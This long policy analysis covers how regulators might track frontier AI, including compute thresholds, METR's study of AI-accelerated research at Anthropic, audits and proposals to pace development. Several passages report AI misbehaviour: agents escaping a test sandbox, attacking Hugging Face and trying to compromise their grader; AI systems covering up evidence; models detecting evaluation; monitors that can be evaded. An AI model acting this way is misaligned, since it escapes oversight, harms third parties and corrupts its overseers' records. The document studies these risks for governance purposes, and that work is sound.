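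Counting the compute used to generate training data can make a bigger difference. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable weights), and generating text takes about two. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on them. Training the student takes 3×10^24 operations, well below the European threshold. Generating the text takes another 2×10^25, which puts the student above the threshold if it is counted.

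A recital in the AI Act says that compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning counts toward a model's training total. This is easy to apply when one company generates the data and trains the student model on it. It is harder when the student's developer bought the text or collected it from the public internet, because the developer may not know which model wrote it or how large that model was. It is also unclear whether the compute used to train the teacher model should count. If it does, every small model taught by a large one is covered, including harmless ones.

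Compute spent on research is even harder to assign. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to find a design that halves the compute needed for training. The developer then trains a successor with 6×10^25 operations instead of 1.2×10^26. The covered model's operations didn't change the successor's weights, but they are the reason it falls below 10^26. Counting them would require a rule for dividing research compute among all the models that benefit, including competitors' models if the developer publishes the design. It seems more practical to report this compute separately. A panel appointed by Newsom recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

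An operation is not a fully standard unit, because chips can do arithmetic faster at lower precision. Nesov notes that older chips usually run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore at least double its operation count with the same chips in the same time, without making its model twice as good.

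### What regulators lose when scale stops predicting ability

Caputo's 2025 paper considers what happens to these laws if developers stop making progress mainly by scaling up pre-training. The first consequence is that regulators lose advance warning. While scale predicted ability, a regulator could learn of a large order for chips and prepare for the model that would be trained on them. If progress comes from a new training method, there may be no outward sign of it until the finished model starts passing tests.

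Caputo also expects more firms to reach the frontier, and by more varied routes. He thinks the EU has implicitly relied on there being a few known leaders whose next model the Commission could designate. With more candidates, the AI Office would have to decide which general-purpose models to examine, and the Act's definition of such a model is too vague to settle that. He concludes that the 10^25 presumption will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it provides a clear cutoff. The EU would then be relying more on compute at a time when compute had become less informative.

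The earlier laws could place heavy duties on a handful of companies and none on anyone else, because only those companies could build a dangerous model. If many can build one, regulators have to accept more gaps in coverage or place duties on more people. Caputo therefore proposes more transparency, more expert staff for regulators, and monitoring of other inputs, including data, compute used to run models and new algorithms.

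Caputo's forecast about pre-training was too pessimistic. He cited reports that the largest developers were disappointed by their latest big training runs, and researchers who blamed a shortage of good text. Charts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since then show pre-training loss continuing to fall, and McCandlish says compute is still an important foundation of AI research. But Caputo's argument about regulation requires only that developers can make large gains without a matching increase in compute. The figures for o1 and o3 support this, whether or not pre-training also keeps improving.

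### A first filter, and the trouble with capability triggers

Supporters of thresholds do not claim that training compute measures danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use thresholds to find models that may be risky, then ask their developers for notification, evaluations and risk assessments. The results of the evaluations and assessments, not the compute figure, would determine which safeguards a developer needs. The paper also calls for regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

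On this view, the threshold should be low because missing a dangerous model is far worse than covering a model unnecessarily, which only requires its developer to submit a notification and perhaps run a few tests. Much of the disagreement between Sacks and Anthropic is then about what a covered developer has to do. A short form would be a minor burden for a startup, but an outside audit of every model might not be.

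Regulating models by what they can do, instead of by training compute, would require a regulator to test each model before deciding whether it needs assessment. These tests take weeks, may come after staff have started using the model, and understate its ability if evaluators stop too early.

A capability threshold can also discourage developers from testing their models thoroughly. Suppose a law places heavy duties on any model that can complete 10-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. In AISI's tests, the best models fall well short of that level with the low token limit and pass it with the high one. A developer could test only with the low limit, report the result truthfully and avoid the duties, while a more careful competitor that tested with the high limit would be subject to them.

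Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying the test or having someone other than the developer run it. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 instead covered models that could "reasonably be expected" to reach a level of performance on commonly used benchmarks, so a developer could not avoid coverage simply by declining to test. Developers also want high scores on general benchmarks, because customers compare those scores, so they have less reason to hide a model's general ability than its ability to hack. But a general score is only an indirect sign of danger, and a developer may not have a reliable one until training is nearly complete.

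A compute threshold gives developers no incentive to test badly, because poor testing does not lower a model's training compute. A developer can lower its compute by training more efficiently, but it would want to do that anyway to save money. This is a good reason to keep compute as one trigger among several, even though it sorts models poorly.

### How far amendment can keep up

The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks in response to developments like better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California provides for periodic review, but the review only produces recommendations, so any change there still has to pass through the legislature. CalMatters reported that legislators could propose new bills when they returned on December 7.

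Before choosing a new compute threshold, officials have to decide whether to raise or lower the current one. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time, because more developers can afford a training run of any given size each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If a single team spent 30 days on each, 300 models would take about 25 years. The forecast may be too high if other developers, like Anthropic, use less compute than outsiders assumed, but the number of models above the threshold is clearly rising. McCandlish, on the other hand, wants to lower the American threshold because capable models are falling below it.

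Both recommendations make sense, for different purposes. To guard against a fixed danger, such as a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, officials have to lower the threshold as training a model with that ability takes less compute. If they want to watch the most advanced models for abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. A law with both aims therefore needs two thresholds, or a compute threshold for the frontier and another trigger for known dangers.

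If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the right compute threshold for a fixed level of danger halves about every four and a half months. A threshold revised once a year will be up to six times too high just before each revision, and one revised every two years will be up to 36 times too high. If the regulator sets each new figure to be right at the middle of the coming year, yearly revision keeps the error within a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. An agency with the power to change the number itself could probably manage yearly revisions, but a legislature that has to pass a bill each time probably could not.

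Legislators could instead write a schedule into the statute that divides the threshold by six each year. This would require no further votes, but it would depend on a rate that researchers know only roughly. After three years the threshold would be 216 times lower. If the true yearly gain had been four, the threshold would be about three times too low, and if it had been twenty, about 37 times too high. An agency would still have to check the schedule against the compute and test results of real models, and developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even Anthropic's general statement had a competitive downside.

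Regulators with good data could correct the level of a compute threshold by amending it often, but this would not fix cases where a weaker model used more compute than a stronger one. GPT-4.5, for example, used more pre-training compute than the stronger GPT-5, so a pre-training threshold low enough to cover GPT-5 would also have covered GPT-4.5. The usual remedy is to set the threshold low and use later tests to separate stronger models from weaker ones, which gives evaluators more models to examine before they have finished with the previous ones.

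## What outsiders can learn about how capabilities are produced

Compute is only one of the things that make models better, and developers reveal even less about the others. The argument's fourth premise is that regulators therefore cannot forecast the next model. They could lack the knowledge they need for any of four reasons:

- The developer withholds a fact.
- The developer discloses the fact, but outsiders cannot check it.
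- Outsiders have the evidence but lack the skill to interpret it.
- The developer does not know the fact either.

Law can help most when companies withhold facts, because a legislature can order companies to disclose them and give inspectors access to records and staff to check what they disclose. Governments can pay for expertise, but people take years to acquire it. If a company doesn't know something itself, a law can only require it to try to find out.

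### An estimate made from outside

In July 2026 METR estimated how much more Anthropic's researchers were getting done with AI, starting from an eightfold increase in code output. A standard formula in economics (Cobb-Douglas) calculates the overall gain by raising the increase in code to the power of the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was one half, researchers would produce 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much as before. A more flexible family of formulas gave 2.75 to 2.91, or 2.33 to 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. All these figures assume that AI helps only with code, so the real gain could be higher.

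The gain could also be lower, because a line of new code may be worth less than a line of old code. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real value of M is 4 and the gain falls to 2. METR noted that Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of this question. Even a correct figure would measure researchers' output, not the pace at which models improve. Experiments also need computing time, which doesn't grow just because people write code faster.

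### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff with access to internal data studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress. They published the results on November 5.

According to the extracts Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute in different areas, historical data on the efficiency of its training methods, staff surveys and counts of code. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Both sides had set the scope of the interviews in advance and left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic decided that information was too sensitive to share even with METR.

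METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These include three unreleased models that METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the first of the three in July and the last in September or October.

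METR allows for more error in its overall judgment than the interval reflects. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, after ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom contributes entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

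METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction, in a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and the index has sometimes understated models' effect on real work.

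METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### The dispute over the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could then disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

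Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If competitors sped up too, the risks that worry METR would get worse.

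The roadmap argument is a good reason not to publish a training method, because a rival company could learn a great deal from it and the public would learn little. But it is a weak reason to withhold the method from a government agency bound to secrecy, since tax authorities and drug regulators already handle valuable company secrets. McCandlish's two reasons favor the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a passage to slow dangerous research or to protect its lead.

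*'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, published by Common Dreams, describes a proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. The law would require all AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone could watch in real time. Academics, auditors, nonprofits and rival companies could then raise the alarm. This would bring in far more reviewers than any agency employs, but it would also give every developer the roadmap that McCandlish wants to withhold. Filing the information confidentially would avoid that danger but exclude most of the reviewers.

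Mowshowitz endorses a quicker remedy, which he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Congress could subpoena METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, without a new statute. But a subpoena obtains the documents that exist on a certain date, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model while METR was still doing its study. A regulator would need a continuing right to new information to keep its forecasts current.

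### Company figures that nobody outside can check

Anthropic volunteers more information about its research than most people would expect of a company in its position. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarizes three sets of measurements the company published in September 2026. As of August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work and took some part in more than 90% of it. In one week of July, the company used 6% of its research and development compute for safety. Anthropic also counted more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time on its internal platform. Its monitors had examined over a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

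These figures are useful, but their meaning depends on choices that only Anthropic can see. The 26% depends on how the company divides its research into pieces of work and what it counts as leading one. If Claude designs and runs twenty experiments to answer a question that a person asked, Anthropic could count twenty pieces led by Claude or one led by a human. A regulator could still learn from changes in the figure if Anthropic kept its definitions the same from year to year.

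The monitoring figure, one blocked decision in 47,000 (more than 21,000 per billion), is harder to interpret. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, as Anthropic believes, or that its monitors miss much of their misbehavior. An outsider can distinguish the two only by attacking the monitors. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026, so it was at least possible to evade the monitors at that time.

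METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows what outsiders can find when a company lets them examine the basis for its figures. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR published its review on May 8 and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

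For the review, Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the list of survey questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Someone with only the published report could have criticized the argument's logic, but would probably not have noticed the miscounted answer.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence. Its own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field in the three months since its release. The lack of such reports only counts as evidence once a model has been in use for some time. By May 8, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the February conclusion did not cover.

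Anthropic's next risk report, in August, raised the same problem with higher stakes. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less sure of this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. METR read the public report, a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

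Timing explains part of the gap between the August report and METR's November figure, because Anthropic finished two of the three unreleased models after the report's cutoff of July 15. But METR was criticizing how the report described the acceleration at the time, so the cutoff date does not fully answer the criticism. Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone, since a company can underestimate its own progress when its tests are saturating. Either way, a regulator with only the public version would have expected slower progress than the evidence supported.

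The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" and notes that the August report said it had not been met. After METR's study, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's line for dramatic acceleration. The published numbers do not settle whether it has. METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of 2, but AI was probably already helping during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so a comparison with the pace before AI assistance would give a higher figure. If the policy counts only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, the figure is lower.

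A law could make such claims checkable by requiring developers to keep the underlying records and let auditors sample them. AVERI, an organization founded in January 2026 by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this access as becoming a legal obligation, and reports that AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315. With access, auditors can recount the survey answers and rerun the calculations. They still have to trust that the records are complete, so the law would also need to penalize omissions.

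METR's study also lacked such a check. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, and it depends on them to let it return. A government auditor with a legal right of entry would not need their permission.

### The shortage of people who can interpret the evidence

If a legislature ordered Anthropic to send METR's complete report to a regulator, the regulator would have to decide whether a change in training efficiency was a one-time gain or the start of a trend, and whether a lack of computing power for experiments would soon cancel it out. METR's staff, who work on such questions full time, still disagreed among themselves at the end of the study. Before seeing the data, they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the subject closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15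 to 1.3 times for the year.

Governments have started to buy this expertise from outside. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that the European Commission hired several groups of specialists, including METR, to help its regulators recognize signs that models are escaping human oversight. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Money is not the main obstacle, since donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026.

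Legislators can raise the salaries of public evaluators and pay for training. In the short run, though, regulators, nonprofits and AI companies are hiring from the same small group, so filling a post at one may leave a post empty at another. This also makes oversight less independent than it looks. If the people who advise the Commission about a developer also reviewed that developer's last report, an error in their method can appear in both the review and the advice, and an official may take their agreement as confirmation.

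A larger staff would help most with evidence that a trained reader can clearly interpret, such as an error in a survey or a misleading baseline. But METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to fit it together.

### What the developer does not know

Anthropic has no ready figure for how much AI speeds up its research. In informal polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's earlier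 research had also found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

An experiment would give a better answer. Researchers could randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, then compare how long the tasks take. METR ran a study like this with software developers, but by February 2026 the comparison was becoming unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were leaving out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR considered its estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI helped.

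Anthropic would have the same difficulty measuring AI's contribution to its own progress. It would have to keep some research teams from using Claude for months, and those teams would complain or fall behind. Without such a comparison, the 80% figure is an informed judgment about how the company would have fared without AI, which nobody has observed. A law could require developers to run these experiments, which is the most useful thing it could do about facts they do not yet know. The results would still come months late and would apply to the models used in the experiment.

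Developers are also unsure what their methods produce. According to IT之家, Kaplan reported that Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Larger models may be better behaved, but Kaplan warned that models have become more aware of being evaluated, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

Automated research is likely to increase this sort of ignorance. When a person invents a training method, they can usually explain what problem it was meant to solve and why they expected it to work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that engineers can give Claude a loosely specified problem and Claude works out the method. People still choose most of the goals, because Claude's judgment about what to pursue remains much weaker than theirs. So a manager may approve a change because it raised a benchmark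 score, without knowing why it worked.

The number of changes makes this worse. Suppose agents test 1,000 small modifications to a training process and keep the 60 that improve the result. Each may have a sensible explanation, but some will work only in combination with others, and a few may work by exploiting a flaw in the test. The developer can measure the total gain but not how much each modification contributed, so it would struggle to predict whether another round would produce as much. METR had data that attributed past progress to specific employees, but such records will become less informative as agents do more of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that faster development could make models harder for people to understand and control.

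Automated research could in principle be easier to audit than human research, because an agent's commands, code and written reasoning can all be logged. Human researchers keep poor records and forget why they rejected past experiments. However, the logs would be enormous, and the developer would need other AI models to read most of them. The logs may also be untrustworthy. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and it wants developers to protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

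Regulators could require developers to store these logs where agents cannot alter them. They could go further and forbid a developer to adopt any major change in its training process until an employee can explain it. Besides extracting information, that rule would slow research to a speed that people can follow.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Defenders of model-by-model regulation can reply that none of this knowledge is necessary. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of how it works. Regulators allow such drugs because patients benefit and the side effects are acceptable. On this view, an AI regulator can likewise test what a model does and ignore how its developer made it.

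The reply is mostly right for a decision about one finished model. If evaluators give a model good tools and a large token budget, and it still cannot help a novice make a weapon, the details of its training matter little. Those details would mainly help evaluators decide where to look. For instance, evaluators would spend more time on cybersecurity if they knew that the developer had trained the model on thousands of hacking exercises.

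The comparison with drugs depends on the product staying fixed and the trial at least roughly resembling ordinary use. The tablets in a pharmacy have the same composition as those in the trial, and they work the same way in both settings. AI developers, however, change their models after testing them, customers use the models with tools that the evaluators never tried, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

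When a product can change, drug regulators look at how it is made as well as at outcomes. They inspect the factories that make biological medicines and require companies to report manufacturing changes, even when the drug's name stays the same. Manufacturers grow many of these medicines in living cells, and a small alteration in the process can change the result. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson replaced a stabilizer in Eprex, an anemia drug sold mainly outside the United States. Over the next few years, more patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Researchers still debate the exact cause.

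The larger difference is that drug regulators seldom have to forecast the next drug. A company cannot sell a new medicine until its trials are over, and it does not use its current medicine to invent the next one. Most AI regulators cannot hold a new model back until they have tested it, and developers use new models for research before releasing them. Officials therefore have to predict what a new model will be able to do if they want to prepare for it.

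Outsiders can roughly predict capabilities without knowing anything about how they are produced. METR's public time-horizon trend held up well through 2026, so the fourth premise is too strong if it means that outsiders cannot forecast at all. Knowing only one part of the process can even mislead them, as it would have misled anyone who used pre-training loss to compare GPT-4o with o3.

Knowing more about how capabilities are produced is most useful when the pace of progress changes. If Anthropic's speed-up came from a single large purchase of chips, a forecaster should expect progress to return to its old rate. If it comes from AI helping with research, better models may speed up the work that produces the next ones, so the higher rate could persist or increase.

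The table below shows how this affects a six-month forecast. It starts from the rate at which Anthropic's best models improved up to Opus 4.6, 13.6 index points a year, and uses the rule of thumb that each five-point gain doubles the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time.

| Assumed pace | Index points gained in six months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 6.8 | 2.6 times |
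| 1.3 times the old rate | 8.8 | 3.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 12.9 | 6 times |
| 3 times | 20.4 | 17 times |

These figures are rough because the rule of thumb comes from models METR has already measured and may not hold for stronger ones. An outsider who saw only the released models and treated Mythos as a single jump might have planned for tasks 2.6 times as long. METR's measured rate implies tasks six times as long, so inside access would have more than doubled the forecast. But METR considers anything from 3.4 to 17 times plausible, so a regulator with all of its data would have been better prepared for fast progress but would still have had to plan for outcomes that differ by a factor of five.

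## Faster assessment or slower development

A regulator who wants to keep judging models one at a time can assess them faster or have developers release them less often. Both ideas entered practical politics in September 2026, when California passed two laws meant to build a profession of outside evaluators and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

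### Licensed private verifiers

Hiring more government evaluators prevents a queue, but few qualified people are available. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies do the checking under government supervision. Joining the scheme would be voluntary. A developer that a private body certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Government could authorize any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

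A standing contract with a verifier would mainly shorten the wait before a review begins. The verifier would not have to negotiate access for every model, and it could prepare its tests while the developer is still training. Running the tests would take as long as before.

The scheme is voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can stay out, and one that joins has a reason to pick the most lenient verifier. Ball includes safeguards to keep verifiers from competing on leniency. Developers that join would gain protection from liability, but Amodei opposes any law that gives companies this protection for complying. Without it, developers would have little reason to join, and a legislature would probably have to make the scheme compulsory.

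*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends regulatory markets, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires companies to buy the services of one. A private regulator that invented a quicker or harder test could sell it to several developers, so it would have a reason to invest in new tests before the old ones saturate. That would shorten the wait for replacement tests, while hiring more people to run the old tests would not.

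Hadfield also proposes a national registry of frontier models, which would speed up the last step, acting on what an assessment finds. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data they used, what tests they ran and what they know about the model's risks. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could quickly halt sales by suspending registrations. Suspension would have much less effect on a model that only the developer's own staff use.

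### California's evaluators and who pays them

One of California's two laws sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The laws could save developers and officials time in finding and vetting evaluators. But California arranged to list evaluators before it had settled what their audits must contain. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

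It is hard to settle what an audit should cover because general-purpose models can go wrong in many ways. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and for audits that also examine the incentives inside AI companies. An audit this thorough would take longer than the tests governments run now.

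The other difficulty is money, because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they test. Some have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind both bills, that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That $200 million a year could pay for far more testing than any nonprofit can afford, but it would also be a lot of money for an evaluator to risk losing.

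Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares developers paying their own evaluators to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would remove the incentive to please a paying client, but evaluators would still fear losing access, which METR has to consider even though it accepts no payment. Evaluators would therefore also need a legal right to access.

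Supporters of mandatory audits disagree about how the mandate affects audit quality. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects organizations to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, gives an example that supports O'Shaughnessy. Anthropic wrote a separate framework alongside its own safety policy to comply with California's SB 53, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". He thinks other developers could easily game a required risk report, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

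### What automation can hurry

Software already runs most benchmarks, and AI agents could take over more of the work, such as repairing broken test software or reading transcripts for signs of cheating. There is some evidence that they can do this sort of work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. Designing new tests is harder to automate. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and judged none of the results useful.

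The time saved depends on how much of a review machines can do. A 30-day review might consist of ten days of automated runs, then ten days of people interpreting the results, then ten days of a study with human volunteers. If better software made the runs ten times faster, the review would still take 21 days. On AISI's steeper growth figures, a cyber finding stays useful for about 29 days, so the faster review would leave officials about a week to act.

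Some tests cannot be made any faster. To measure whether a model helps novices carry out the steps of a biological attack, evaluators have to wait for the novices to do the work and for any cells they culture to grow. Timing a person on a 160-hour task takes four working weeks, and evaluators must do this before they can use the task to measure a model. They can recruit volunteers and time people on new tasks before the model exists, but they cannot measure how much it helps someone until that person can use it.

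Using AI for interpretation would save more days but carry a higher risk. An AI reviewer trained with the same method as the model under test may have the same blind spots. People would need to check a sample of the reviewer's judgments, with a larger sample for the most important findings.

### Approval before release

If regulators can't assess a model fast enough, a government can delay its release until they finish. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued in June 2026 for government authority over risky deployments, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for a power to stop dangerous models. If a model can't be released until its review is complete, the regulator always reaches a finding before customers get the model, whether the review takes 30 days or 90.

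Delaying a model's release does not stop the developer's own staff from using newer models. In the earlier example, the company releases each model after 60 days of internal use, and its staff begin using the successor 15 days later. If a regulator adds 60 days to the wait, the release moves from day 60 to day 120, and by then staff have had the successor for 45 days. The delay better protects the public from an untested model, but it widens the gap between what the regulator has approved and what the company is using.

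The incident that did most to start the pacing debate involved a model that no release gate would have covered. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws when about 1,200 of them escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. Hundreds then attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the software grading the test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that roughly 95% of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model.

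A gate may even encourage developers to keep strong models in-house. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would help against misuse by customers but not against theft, sabotage or escape, and outsiders would know less about the most advanced models than they do now.

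### Amodei's case for pacing

Slowing development avoids this problem, because a model that does not exist yet cannot be in use anywhere. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are *developed* in a country. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

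On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower development had become necessary. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown him what misaligned agents would try to do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

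Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough that they can align and safeguard each one and outsiders can confirm that they have. He thought a pause made little sense when others proposed it in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

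His plan has three parts. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He relies on the evaluators for verification. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to follow.

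### The law he asks for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block training or internal use as well as release.
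- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures.

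He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. He also rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable.

The proposed waiting period starts much closer to the date when danger begins than a release gate does. It also gives evaluators a usable deadline. A 30-day review would fit inside a 60-day wait and leave officials a month to act, so evaluators could report a finding before the model had helped to build its successor. But staff could still use the model for other work during the wait, and a thief could still steal it.

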